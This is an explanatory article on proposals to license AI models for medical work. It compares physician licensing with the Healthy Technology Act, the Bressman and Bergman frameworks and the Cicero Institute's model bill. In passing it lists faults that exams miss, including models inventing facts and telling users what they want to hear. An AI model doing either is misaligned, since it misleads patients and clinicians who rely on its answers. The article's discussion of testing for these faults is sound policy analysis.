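# Licensing AI Models for Professional Work: Exams, Updates and Revocation

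## What a professional license does, and what it would mean for a model to hold one

A professional license is permission from a public authority to do work that is illegal without it. In the United States, the states issue most of these licenses, and physicians, lawyers, teachers, real estate brokers and barbers commonly need one. About 22 percent of employed Americans held a license in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics article *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (2016). Among healthcare practitioners and technicians, the share was close to three-quarters.

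Several groups now propose that an AI model, a program trained on large amounts of text and other data to answer questions and carry out tasks, should hold something like a professional license. In the fullest version, the model would pass the profession's exams, work for a while under human supervision, receive permission for a defined set of tasks, and lose that permission if it performed badly. Most of the proposals come from medicine, and they borrow heavily from how physicians earn, keep and sometimes lose the right to practice.

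### How a physician gets and keeps a license

Each US state and territory has a Medical Practice Act, a statute that sets the requirements for practicing medicine and gives a medical board the power to enforce them. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents these boards, says these laws are meant to protect the public from improper, unlawful or incompetent practice.

The route to a medical license starts with a medical degree, which usually takes four years after college. Accrediting bodies vet American medical schools so that licensing boards don't have to evaluate each applicant's education themselves. The degree alone does not give graduates the right to practice. In most jurisdictions, according to FSMB's *About Physician Licensure*, graduates without a license may not even present themselves to the public as physicians.

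Candidates also take a national exam in several parts, either the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) or its counterpart for graduates of osteopathic schools, COMLEX-USA. Students usually take the first two parts before they graduate and the last one during hospital training. Because the boards all rely on these exams, they can judge candidates from different schools by a common standard. Many boards cap the number of attempts and require people who fail repeatedly to get more training before they try again. Most also set a time limit for finishing all the parts, so that a new license holder's knowledge is reasonably current.

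After graduation, a doctor spends three to seven years in residency, treating patients under the supervision of senior physicians. The state board usually issues a training permit for this period that allows practice only within the residency program. Every board requires at least one year of this training before it grants a full license, and some require two or three. An exam can show that a candidate knows the right dose, but supervisors can also see whether she notices that a patient is an exception, and they can stop the order if she does not.

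The board's staff then verify the degree, training and exam results, search a national database for past discipline, and read the applicant's answers about health, malpractice judgments and criminal convictions. Some applicants must also attend an interview. This review concerns honesty and fitness, which the exams measure poorly.

A state medical license covers the "general, undifferentiated practice of medicine", in FSMB's words. Boards do not issue it by specialty, so nothing in the license itself stops a psychiatrist from taking out an appendix. A license's scope of practice is the set of acts, settings and degrees of independence it allows, and for most other health professions it is much narrower. Pharmacists, for example, can refill a prescription but typically cannot renew one that has run out (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

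Hospitals narrow what a licensed physician may do. A hospital grants privileges, meaning permission to perform particular treatments on its premises, after looking at the physician's specific abilities. It would refuse a psychiatrist permission to perform surgery, for example. PracticeLink's *You've got the degree and the training. How about the license?* contrasts the hospital's review with the state's, which concentrates on education and training.

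A medical license lasts one or two years in most states. To renew it, physicians must show that they have kept to acceptable standards of practice and ethics, and nearly all states also require continuing medical education. They do not ordinarily have to retake the licensing exam. This system rests on the assumptions that a physician who passed at thirty is much the same practitioner at forty, with more experience, and that complaints will reveal the exceptions.

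State medical boards receive complaints about physicians from patients, hospitals, colleagues, government agencies and other states' boards. The board investigates, holds a hearing if the case warrants one, and must give the physician due process. If patients face immediate harm, it can suspend the license before the investigation ends. It can also issue a reprimand or fine, require courses, impose probation, restrict the physician's practice (by banning prescribing, for instance), or suspend or revoke the license. Suspension lasts for a set time or until the physician meets some condition, whereas revocation ends the right to practice in that state. FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* distinguishes discipline from malpractice claims, which are about compensation. An insurer may settle a claim without anyone deciding who was at fault, so boards treat a run of settlements as a reason to look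 closer, not as proof of incompetence.

Discipline by one state's medical board has effects elsewhere. The Federation of State Medical Boards alerts boards within 24 hours when another state disciplines one of their license holders, so that a physician cannot move without the new state's board knowing. A physician whose license is restricted can also lose her specialty certification. *The Effect of State Medical Board Action on ABMS Specialty Board Certification* (2019) describes this as a problem for the state boards, since a penalty meant to rehabilitate a physician may keep her from working.

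### License, certification, privileges and device clearance

Arguments over AI suffer because people use the words "license," "certification," "privileges" and "authorization" loosely. Consider a cardiologist in Ohio who places a stent, a small mesh tube, in a patient's artery. Her state license makes it legal for her to practice medicine. Her certification from a specialty board shows that she has met that board's standard in cardiology. She may legally practice without it, though hospitals tend to want it. Her privileges are the hospital's permission to place stents there. The stent itself needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices. The FDA decides, based on evidence about a stated use, whether the manufacturer may sell it.

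A credential is a license if the work is illegal without it, whatever it is called. Some states call their teaching credential a "certification", but the BLS article counts it as a license because a state government issues it and many teaching jobs legally require it. Dietitians need a license in Florida but not in New Jersey, though the job is the same.

Medical software already falls under the FDA's device rules. The FDA has cleared programs that flag possible strokes on brain scans, for example. Clearance lets the company sell the program, but a licensed physician still reviews the flag and decides what to do. An AI system that decides by itself to renew a patient's blood pressure pills does not fit this division well. It is a product, which the FDA regulates, but it also performs an act that state law reserves for licensed prescribers. Most proposals for licensing AI try to deal with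 that overlap.

### What counts as "the model"

The word "model" can mean at least two things. A model version is one fixed set of weights, released under a name or a date. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. A deployed system is a version together with its instructions, the tools and data it can reach, and the safeguards around it. Patients and clinicians interact only with deployed systems. The same version might power a general chat app and a hospital service that reads the patient's lab results before it answers, and the two could perform very differently on the same case. An exam result therefore applies only to the setup that took the exam.

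Many identical copies of one model version can also run at once. A physician's license covers one person, who can see perhaps a few dozen patients a day, while a license for a model version would cover as many conversations as its operators have computers to run. Evidence about the version could build up quickly, since mistakes in Provo and Miami would count toward the same practitioner's record. A flaw would also be more dangerous, because every copy would have it. Identical copies can still give different answers, because the response varies with the wording of the question, the records the system can see and some deliberate randomness in how models produce text.

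### Who or what would hold the license

A license for AI could attach to a model version, to a function in a particular setting, or to a company.

Licensing a specific model version is the option closest to how people are licensed. A named set of weights would take the exams, complete a supervised period and be licensed for a defined scope of practice. This is appealing because the version, unlike a person, stays the same after it is examined. But the weights cannot affect patients until someone deploys them, and a version cannot pay damages or respond to a licensing board.

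A license for a function would cover a task under stated conditions, such as renewing cholesterol drugs for adults at one chain of clinics with a pharmacist on call. The American Medical Association (AMA) uses the word "licensure" for AI in roughly this sense. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) makes the related suggestion that the professions generally use narrower credentials, each certifying a specific AI-assisted workflow. Lovén points to aviation, which separates the pilot's certificate from the type rating, an added qualification for a particular kind of aircraft.

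A company license would go to the business that runs the service, much as a pharmacy holds a license alongside the pharmacists who work in it. The Cicero Institute, a policy group that writes model bills for state legislatures, takes this approach in its proposed AI Clinical Services Act. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, compares that bill with the AMA's framework. Bihorac observes that a company can be fined and can lose its license, but that the software makes the decision about the patient.

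Suppose an AI system renews a blood thinner for a patient whose latest lab results should have ruled it out, and the state withdraws the license. If the license belongs to the model version, every clinic using that version has to stop, including clinics whose own safeguards would have caught the error. If it belongs to the function, renewals of that drug stop in that setting and other uses continue. If it belongs to the company, the company has to stop, but a competitor can immediately offer a service on the same weights. The right result depends on whether the fault lay in the weights, in the way someone connected the model to the records, or in the company's decision to ignore earlier warnings.

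Hospitals might well add their own check, whoever held the license. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, physician Eric Bressman asked what it would mean to credential the tools locally if models held licenses. Another participant gave a reason for local checks, noting that good performance reports from the vendor of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely known sepsis-warning program, did not guarantee good results in a given hospital's patients.

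Professional licensing is separate from proposals to license the development of powerful AI. Under those proposals, a regulator would decide whether a company may train or release a very capable model, because of concerns about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of human control. A clinic could not learn from such a permit whether the model can manage diabetes, and a small model that raised no such concerns might still need a professional license before it could prescribe insulin.

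### The legal position in late 2026

Professional licenses in the United States go to people and, in some fields, to firms. Lovén points out that it still takes a licensed physician to prescribe, a licensed attorney to appear in court and a licensed engineer to sign off on a bridge, even where a model has done much of the drafting. The rules control who signs but give little guidance on what the signature means when software did most of the reasoning.

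No comprehensive federal framework covers medical AI. In August 2026 the FDA put out a discussion paper on regulating generative AI tools according to risk, with the closest attention to tools that take clinical action, but Horowitz (2026) reports in *States are writing their own playbook* that it is too early to know what rules will follow. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and by the end of July 33 had become law in 22 states, according to Tanner. Utah has gone furthest toward letting AI prescribe, through supervised pilots, and Vaidya (2026) describes some of these in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* as possible steps to care without human review. A company operating nationally would have to satisfy each state separately, and Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI,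 told Tanner that companies may decide the smaller states are "not worth it".

The main federal proposal is the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced on January 7, 2025. Federal drug law lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and it leaves the states to decide who that is. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, the bill would add AI and machine learning technology to the definition on two conditions. A state statute must authorize the technology to prescribe the drug, and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorized the technology. The FDA can do so through several routes, which range from full premarket approval, the most demanding, to emergency use authorization, which requires much less evidence.

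In ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), Stephan Fihn, an internist at the University of Washington, objected that the bill does not specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician must review the order. His objection about drugs is only partly fair. Legisletter's *H.R. 238* highlights the words "the drug involved", which tie the authorization to particular drugs, so a state could allow an AI to prescribe statins but not opioids. The bill does not address settings or physician review, and would leave both to the states and the FDA.

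It also creates no exam, supervised period, renewal or disciplinary board. Its phrase "licensed by law" amounts to a state's permission combined with a device clearance. It does not define the "technology" that would count as the practitioner. Since the FDA acts on products, the practitioner would in effect be a specific product from one manufacturer, which is closer to a deployed system than to model weights alone.

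The House referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day Schweikert introduced it. As of August 2026, Modern Action's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a page that helps voters write to their representatives about the bill, listed no later action and no scheduled vote. Schweikert's earlier version, from January 2023, never left committee. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

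## The case for licensing the model as a practitioner

Since at least 2024, physicians and health policy scholars have been designing the exams and oversight that the Healthy Technology Act lacks, mostly by adapting the way clinicians earn and keep their licenses.

David Blumenthal, a physician and former president of the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, set out the idea in the journal *NEJM AI* that year with Bakul Patel, who works on digital health regulation at Google. They wanted generative AI tools to go through training, testing, licensing and supervision as strict as a clinician's. McKnight's Senior Living, a publication for care home operators, reported that their comparison with clinicians included degree programs and continuing education.

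The FDA judges each product on evidence about a stated use, but a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, will respond to almost any question. Harvard Business Review's *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024) put the number of possible health care uses in the tens of thousands, far too many to study separately.

Licensing boards have never tested a physician on every disease she will meet in forty years of practice. After her exams and residency, the board lets her treat conditions that came up in neither, knowing that it can discipline her later. Patel and Blumenthal returned to the subject in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026, and *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) quotes their view of generative AI "as a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device".

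Their own version is fairly mild. They describe an oversight mechanism, not a regulatory scheme, and suggest that either the FDA or a new public-private national board could certify and decertify tools. Without a law barring uncertified tools from clinical work, this would be certification rather than licensing.

The argument for licensing can succeed even if a model thinks nothing like a physician. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, believes models don't think like physicians and still found the licensing idea interesting. But the argument does require that good work on a sample of tasks predict good work on the rest. For people it usually does. A cardiologist who manages heart failure well, for example, will seldom get a simple dose wrong. McCoy warned in a Medscape article, reposted as Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure”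 of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), that a model can do superbly on one test and fail abysmally on another, which he calls the "fragile frontier".

### Why the device rules fit badly

The most detailed version of the proposal is *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, by Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. They noted that the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools under its medical software rules, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. They argued that general-purpose models strain those rules and that a license would be more reliable.

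*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarizes three objections to the FDA's device rules. First, reviewers examine a fixed algorithm once, but developers update generative models often, and further training or a change of company policy can alter how a model behaves. Second, reviewers expect a narrow label, such as the classification of high-risk lung lesions, whereas one general model might read a scan, suggest a dose and counsel the patient. Third, the rules are designed for a single manufacturer, but today one company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it and a third may supply plug-ins, so it is unclear who is responsible for the result.

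The argument about manufacturers is the weakest reason to prefer a license, because a licensing board would face the same problem. It would still have to decide which of the three companies to deal with when something went wrong.

Much medical AI avoids FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted five categories of low-risk software, including clinical decision support, which helps physicians diagnose patients or choose treatments without making the decision itself. Developers now put nearly all AI platforms in that category, according to the Medscape article. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reported in April that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI model.

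A skeptic could answer that the FDA should enforce its existing rules before anyone replaces them. Bressman himself believes that Doctronic, software that already renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, meets the FDA's definition of a device. Enforcement might work well for a product like this, which has one stated task, but it would help less with a general model that clinicians consult about all kinds of questions.

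Bressman also draws on the history of his profession. States began licensing physicians in the late nineteenth century, when unevenly trained practitioners competed to sell dubious remedies. The Flexner Report of 1910, a survey of medical schools in North America, exposed wide differences in quality and prompted reforms that standardized training. He sees a similar free-for-all among AI companies today, which define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate, and deploy their models with a promise to study performance later.

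### From AI board exams to digital boards

Bressman and colleagues propose a scheme in which a developer would apply for a core license for its base model, the general-purpose model underlying its products, and define the competencies the model needs for its intended work. Trang (2025) adds in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* that the licensing authority would then set the scope of practice. A January 2026 brief from Penn LDI lists each stage beside its human counterpart.

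The model would first take "AI national board examinations", technical tests with a minimum standard for each competency the authority had defined. If it passed, it would enter a "residency", a supervised pilot at a health system with AI experience that was nationally accredited as an "implementation center".

The license would list the functions the model may perform, such as interpreting images, the patients it may serve and how independently it may act. The licensing authority would also issue guidance on how closely a clinician should supervise each function. Bressman and colleagues take physician assistants and nurse practitioners as their precedent. These clinicians examine and treat patients, many under a supervision or collaboration agreement with a physician. A model might draft replies to patients' messages with occasional checks but need a physician's approval for every antibiotic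 dose.

Within that scope, each hospital's AI governance committee would vet the hospital's planned use of the model, grant local privileges and track quality. If results fell below the hospital's thresholds, the committee could withdraw a privilege or switch the model off without waiting for the licensing authority, just as a hospital can suspend a surgeon's privileges while her state license remains valid.

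Every year, the developer would rerun updated tests for each competency and report measures of clinical performance to the board. These requirements would be stricter than any that physicians face. An annual exam would take a physician weeks of study and days away from patients, while a model can answer thousands of questions overnight.

"Digital boards" would receive and investigate complaints. They could put an AI system on probation, order the developer to patch the model or add safeguards, and suspend or revoke the license. An order to patch resembles the remedial course a medical board may require of a physician, except that the patch would correct every copy of the model at once. The patched model would also differ slightly from the one that passed the exam. It is uncertain whether developers would fear the boards' penalties as physicians do.

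The boards would maintain a public database of disciplined models and the plans for correcting them, where a clinic considering a model, or a patient about to use one, could look it up. Disciplinary actions against physicians go to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals and boards can search but the public cannot.

Bressman and colleagues would make liability for harm depend on how independently the model could act. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while the model held a restricted license or performed higher-risk functions. Where the model could act more independently, which they would allow for lower-risk functions, the developer would be liable, including for malpractice. They expect clear rules to help an insurance market for AI develop.

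A drawback of this division is that the company that built the model would carry the least malpractice risk where a mistake could do the most damage. A developer might also prefer to keep a restricted license and leave hospitals to face the lawsuits, although a system that needs no supervising clinician would presumably sell for more.

Bressman and colleagues would ideally have a new federal digital licensing board run the whole system, but they also describe how existing bodies could share the work. The FDA could assess models before release, so developers would not have to apply to fifty states. State medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline, and a federal body could keep their standards consistent.

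### A rural clinic's AI, from exam to license

Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania, the physician Robert Wachter and the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel made a second proposal in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in *JAMA* in April 2026. It concerns a narrower class of systems, agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case.

In the interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave an example of how their license would work. A rural federally qualified health center, a clinic that receives federal money to serve an area short of medical care, has lost most or all of its physicians and wants an AI to provide primary care.

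The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the USMLE and any relevant specialty board exams. This is a higher bar than physicians face, since they need only pass. How well such a score measures a model's competence is disputed.

The AI would then start work at the clinic under supervision, seeing a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed the cases. If it performed adequately, it would receive a license for a defined scope in that clinic. For instance, it might be allowed to take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The license would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout, and would then need to be renewed.

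A patient who now waits weeks for an appointment, or drives for hours, could have an online visit with the AI instead. It would take a full history and work through the problem, which might be enough for some routine cases. It would refer anything serious or outside its scope to a human.

In the example, the clinic wants the AI because it has so few physicians, yet the supervised period requires clinicians to review cases. Remote clinicians could probably do this, though they would know less about the town and its patients. And as long as the license excluded prescribing, a patient with a bacterial infection would still need a clinician to approve the antibiotic. That might take a few minutes instead of a full visit, so the clinic could treat more patients.

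This system would require an act of Congress. Bergman and his co-authors propose an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, with authority to certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. Developers would fund the office through fees, as drug and device companies help fund the FDA, and could consult it before applying for certification. The office would set its benchmarks with help from specialty boards and the organizations that accredit residency programs and hospitals.

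Federal certification would bind the states. Bergman points out that a president cannot override state law by executive order, because the Constitution leaves that to Congress. He would accept an override only if it came with a real federal standard. States would make rules on scope of practice, supervision, enforcement, transparency and insurance coverage, but would not judge clinical competence.

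### The argument from the physician shortage

Bergman's proposal relies more heavily on the shortage of doctors than Bressman's does. An opinion article in STAT News (2026) cites projections of a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians over the next decade, especially in primary care and in rural areas. Adding places in medical schools and residency programs would take years to ease the shortage.

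In Bergman's view, AI can either make existing clinicians more productive or handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision. He argues that the supply of clinicians limits the gains from productivity, that having each clinician see more patients a day may worsen burnout, and that only the second approach adds real capacity.

He probably understates what productivity could do. The United States has roughly a million practicing physicians, so a 5 percent gain would be equivalent to adding about 50,000, the size of the gap he describes. But a time-saving tool at a Boston hospital does nothing for a clinic that has no doctor, and doctors don't always use the time they save to see more patients. Eve Rittenberg, a primary care physician in Boston, told Medscape that software that writes up her patient visits lets her leave the office on time almost every day. She described the benefit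 as regaining time rather than seeing more patients.

Companies make the shortage argument too. According to Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026), the founders of Doctronic, the firm behind the Utah pilot, have answered critics by claiming that the greatest risk in health care is to keep relying on a system that cannot meet demand. More capacity would also raise spending, at least for a while. The article cites a projection by the research firm PitchBook of $5.9 trillion in additional medical costs by the late 2030s, as AI leads to more diagnoses and treatment.

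A shortage justifies letting an AI treat patients who would otherwise see nobody. Emanuel has since made a bolder argument that would apply even where doctors are plentiful. In August 2026 he, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and others published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in *JAMA*. They contend that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than a physician alone, a physician who corrects it will introduce more errors than she removes.

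Wachter, Emanuel's co-author on the licensing proposal, disagrees. He expects the best care to come from physicians aided by AI, and calls care from AI alone medicine's "economy class". Their disagreement affects what should happen after an AI is licensed. If Emanuel is right, the restrictions on the rural clinic's AI should loosen as quickly as the evidence allows, because unnecessary supervision would harm patients. If Wachter is right, the clinic should keep trying to hire doctors and treat its AI as the second-best option.

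The evidence for Emanuel's position comes mostly from simulated cases. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol called it unproven for this reason, and that Emanuel agreed that only a few of the studies were done in real clinical settings. Two of the paper's authors also have money at stake. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs a virtual primary care company.

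### Where the two proposals differ

Bressman and Bergman support each other's general approach, but their licenses would work differently.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the license covers | A developer's base model, for listed functions | A model in one setting, for a defined scope |
| Exam | New tests designed for AI | All three USMLE steps and relevant specialty boards, at or above the human median |
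| Who examines | A federal digital licensing board, or the FDA | An Office of Clinical AI Oversight |
| Supervised practice | Accredited implementation centers | The clinic that will use the AI |
| Who disciplines | Digital boards, or state medical boards with a federal coordinator | States, through enforcement of their own rules |
| Renewal | Yearly tests and performance reports | Every one or two years |

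The choice between licensing a base model and licensing a model in its setting has the largest practical consequences. Suppose two hundred rural clinics want the same AI. With a core license, the developer would qualify once and each clinic would decide on local privileges. With a license for one setting, each clinic might need its own supervised period, which would be slow and expensive unless the federal office let similar clinics share results.

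The single-setting license would rest on better evidence, though. Results from an implementation center with a strong AI team and complete electronic records are little help in predicting what will happen at a small clinic when a patient's records are missing. Chevon Rariy, a physician on the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, told Craven that AI needs validation beyond academic medical centers, including in community clinics, home care and virtual care. Bergman makes a related criticism of a White House order on powerful AI models, which he says provides for review of the model when the clinical risk lies in how someone deploys it. The same criticism applies to a core license unless local committees review deployment well enough to compensate, and a clinic with no physicians may not have a committee.

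The two also disagree about exams. Twelve days before Bergman's proposal appeared, Bressman wrote that passing a board-style exam was no longer a meaningful benchmark. He wants models tested for faults that exam questions miss, such as inventing facts, telling users what they want to hear and giving unpredictable answers. Bergman treats the physicians' exams as an entry requirement and relies on the supervised cases for the rest of the assessment.

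Bressman gives the more complete answer on discipline, with a dedicated board, a set of penalties and a public record. Bergman's division of labor could also leave a certified AI with nowhere to work. A state could not reject the federal finding that the AI was competent, but it would control scope of practice and might still forbid the AI to do anything useful. Congress would have to specify how much a state could restrict the AI.

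### Objections from the accompanying editorial

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye responded in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, published alongside Bressman's article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and are broadly sympathetic. They accept that generative models make mistakes similar to human ones, through gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgment, and that supervision could vary with the task. They think existing rules can handle many single-purpose AI tools, and they leave three questions open about other tools.

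They expect some central regulation to remain necessary, because someone has to assess a model's particular potential for harm before patients use it. Both sets of proposers agree. Bressman and colleagues kept a role for the FDA before release, and Bergman and colleagues would create a federal office. A license would therefore add to federal review rather than replace it. Bressman told Medscape that stronger oversight after release was perhaps the most important part of the plan, because he does not consider such oversight a strength of the FDA.

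Rittenberg and colleagues also doubt that anyone can easily reproduce the medical boards' expertise for AI. A board investigating a physician can read the chart, question her and hear from her colleagues, but to investigate an AI it would need logs of what the system saw and engineers who could tell a fault in the model from a fault in its connection to the patient's records. The proposers would create new bodies, but the organizations that Bergman would ask for benchmarks are mainly experts in clinical training and hospital quality, so the new office would have to find its engineers elsewhere.

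State boards may not give up the role willingly. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only after it was made. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the agencies in charge declined, citing the safeguards in the agreement. Bressman, too, thinks the state has in effect licensed a machine. He told the AP that Utah is "giving something that is not human a medical license" (quoted in The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*).

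The third open question is who takes responsibility for an AI's decisions and pays for its errors, which Rittenberg and colleagues call thorny. Bressman's proposed sliding scale answers it in theory, but leaves supervising clinicians liable for the riskiest functions. Rariy considers it unrealistic to expect overstretched clinicians to audit every output. Some would therefore be liable for mistakes they had no real chance to catch. Bergman gives the deploying institution "real responsibility", including for local testing, reporting harm and retiring tools that fail. Emanuel told Southwick in August that arrangements for oversight, liability and payment were all still missing.

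McCoy expects courts to fill part of the gap as malpractice suits add safeguards piecemeal. In Nonalgorithmic, Bihorac discusses the bills that state legislatures will consider in 2027 and asks whom the patient can name if something goes wrong. Under these two proposals, the patient could name the clinician, the hospital or the developer, depending on the function and the degree of autonomy, but not the model, even though the model passed the exam.

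## The case for licensing the company that runs the model

Supporters of company licensing want the state to license the business that offers the service rather than the software, because the business has assets, an insurer and managers who can change how the service works. A model cannot pay damages, but a court can order the company to pay them, and a state can fine the company or shut it down.

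The fullest version of this proposal comes from the Cicero Institute. Its summary for legislators, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, argues that regulating complex code is a federal job, while states already regulate whoever does a doctor's work. A state licensing office has investigators and lawyers but probably nobody who could examine a neural network. It could still find out whether a service had harmed patients and whether it had reported its errors and paid its claims.

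Company licensing also settles which firm a licensing board should discipline when several contributed to the system. The board disciplines the firm that offers the service to patients, and that firm can seek compensation from its suppliers under its contracts with them.

The idea conflicts with a long-standing rule in many American states, though, which bars ordinary corporations from practicing medicine so that business owners don't direct clinical decisions. Cicero's bill would waive that rule as far as a company needs to hold the new license and bill for its services. In its place, companies whose AI acts on patients would owe them a duty of loyalty. For example, they could not show advertisements during a medical visit, and regulators could audit whether the companies steered patients to affiliated pharmacies.

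### What the AI Clinical Services Act would require

The Cicero Institute published version 2.0 of its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), on August 17, 2026. The bill would create a new type of health care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", which is a corporate or legal entity. Developing or owning a model would require no license, so OpenAI would not need one merely because a telehealth company built its service on an OpenAI model.

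Whether a service needs a license depends on what the AI does and how serious the patient's condition is. The levels run from L0 to L3.

| Patient's condition | AI gives information | AI suggests options | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | L2 | L3 |
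| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | L1 | L2 | L3 |

L0 is for exempt services that choose to be licensed, mainly so they can bill insurers themselves. L1 applies when people rely on the AI's suggestions in place of a clinician's independent judgment. Companies with an L2 or L3 license could order tests and prescribe any drug within their approved scope except controlled substances such as opioids.

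A service that already had FDA clearance for the same use would qualify automatically for a "Class B" license. "Class A" would cover services that do not rely on the FDA, on the theory that they provide professional care and are not devices. This is the Act's boldest legal claim, and a state law cannot make it true. Under its own terms, the Act does not authorize conduct that federal law expressly prohibits. If the FDA decided that a Class A service was an unauthorized device, as Bressman believes Doctronic's software is, the state license would not protect the company.

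The director of the state's occupational licensing division would grant, suspend and revoke licenses. A nine-member board appointed by the governor would advise the director. It would have four licensed clinicians, one member of the public and four people with expertise in fields such as health technology, ethics or patient safety. The January version of the bill, *The AI Medical Services Act* from the Cicero Institute, gave the licensing power to an independent eleven-member board.

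The board would only advise on most matters, but the director could not adopt a general rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do, or that raised a new barrier to entering the market, without a two-thirds vote of the board. Any four of the nine members could therefore block such a rule. The director would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and use the least restrictive remedy.

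No other licensing board could interfere either. The state medical board, for instance, could not forbid physicians to rely on a licensed AI service.

Cicero posted version 2.1 on September 25. The revision kept the main terms, according to Nonalgorithmic, including the two-thirds vote, the 90-day deadline for the state's decision, the two-year provisional license, the cap on damages and the protection for each company's medical director.

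### A blood pressure service, from application to full license

Suppose a company wants its AI to renew blood pressure prescriptions without a clinician checking each one, in a state that has adopted version 2.0. High blood pressure is a chronic condition and the AI would act alone, so the company needs L3. It could not avoid licensing by calling the drugs preventive, because preventive care also requires L3 when a service acts alone.

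The company applies on March 1. It must show malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients. The Act gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example. The company also posts a bond of at least $50,000, files a plan for winding down the service, and submits to background checks on its main owners and officers. It names a responsible official, who receives legal papers. It also names a medical director, a physician licensed in the state, who oversees the service's clinical scope, safety procedures and quality checks. One physician may fill both roles.

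The director has 30 days to tell the company what is missing from the application. If the director hasn't done so by March 31, the application counts as complete, and the director then has 90 days, until June 29, to grant or deny the license. An ethics review of the company's research on patients could add another 30 days.

If the director misses the June deadline, the company can swear under penalty of perjury that it meets the minimum requirements and automatically receive a provisional license. That license lasts 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes first. The company could therefore renew prescriptions from the end of June until late September without anyone at the state having judged whether its service was safe.

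A provisional license ordinarily lasts at least two years, a period the Act calls a regulatory sandbox. The director could confine the company to a few rural counties, limit it to 500 patients, exclude certain drugs and require a physician to confirm the first several hundred renewals. Since the director chooses these limits, a license issued by default would presumably start without most of them.

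Some of the limits are also easy to get around. A patient outside the approved counties, or beyond the cap of 500, could still use the service if she consented and a physician attested that she had a "high need". Having more than one chronic condition qualifies as high need, and many people with high blood pressure also have diabetes or kidney disease. The Act does not require the physician to be independent of the company. The rules on which drugs the AI may renew and how many renewals a physician must confirm would still apply to her.

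Before treating a patient, the company must have her acknowledge that the provider is an AI without routine human oversight. It must also tell her that the license is provisional and that state law may limit the damages she can recover.

Now suppose the AI renews her lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug that can raise potassium, even though a recent test showed her potassium was dangerously high. She ends up in the hospital. The Act treats her as the company's patient, so she can sue for malpractice and recover all her medical bills and lost wages. Each state would set a cap on what she could recover for pain and suffering. The cap would not apply if the company was grossly negligent or reckless, or if it was not in substantial compliance with the Act. The company would also have to report the event to the state.

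After two years, the company can apply for a full license, which permits practice statewide. To grant it, the director must find that the AI has performed at least as well as a reasonably careful clinician in the same specialty. A company that can clearly demonstrate this sooner may ask to convert early, and the Act sets no minimum period for that. A more cautious company could start at L2, with a clinician able to intervene, and use its results to apply for L3.

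The Act leaves the director to decide what level of performance is good enough. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI asked whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be acceptable for software that detects sepsis, and told Tanner, "We don't know the answer to these questions." A demanding standard might also count as a new barrier to the market, in which case the director would need six votes on the board to adopt it.

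Small trials would also make the comparison with clinicians difficult. If 500 patients renewed every three months for two years, the company would have data on 4,000 renewals. If careful clinicians wrongly approve a dangerous renewal once in every 2,000 renewals, they would be expected to make two such errors in this group, and an AI that was twice as dangerous would be expected to make four. But clinicians as careful as usual would make four or more by chance about one time in seven, so the director could not easily tell whether the AI was more dangerous than they were.

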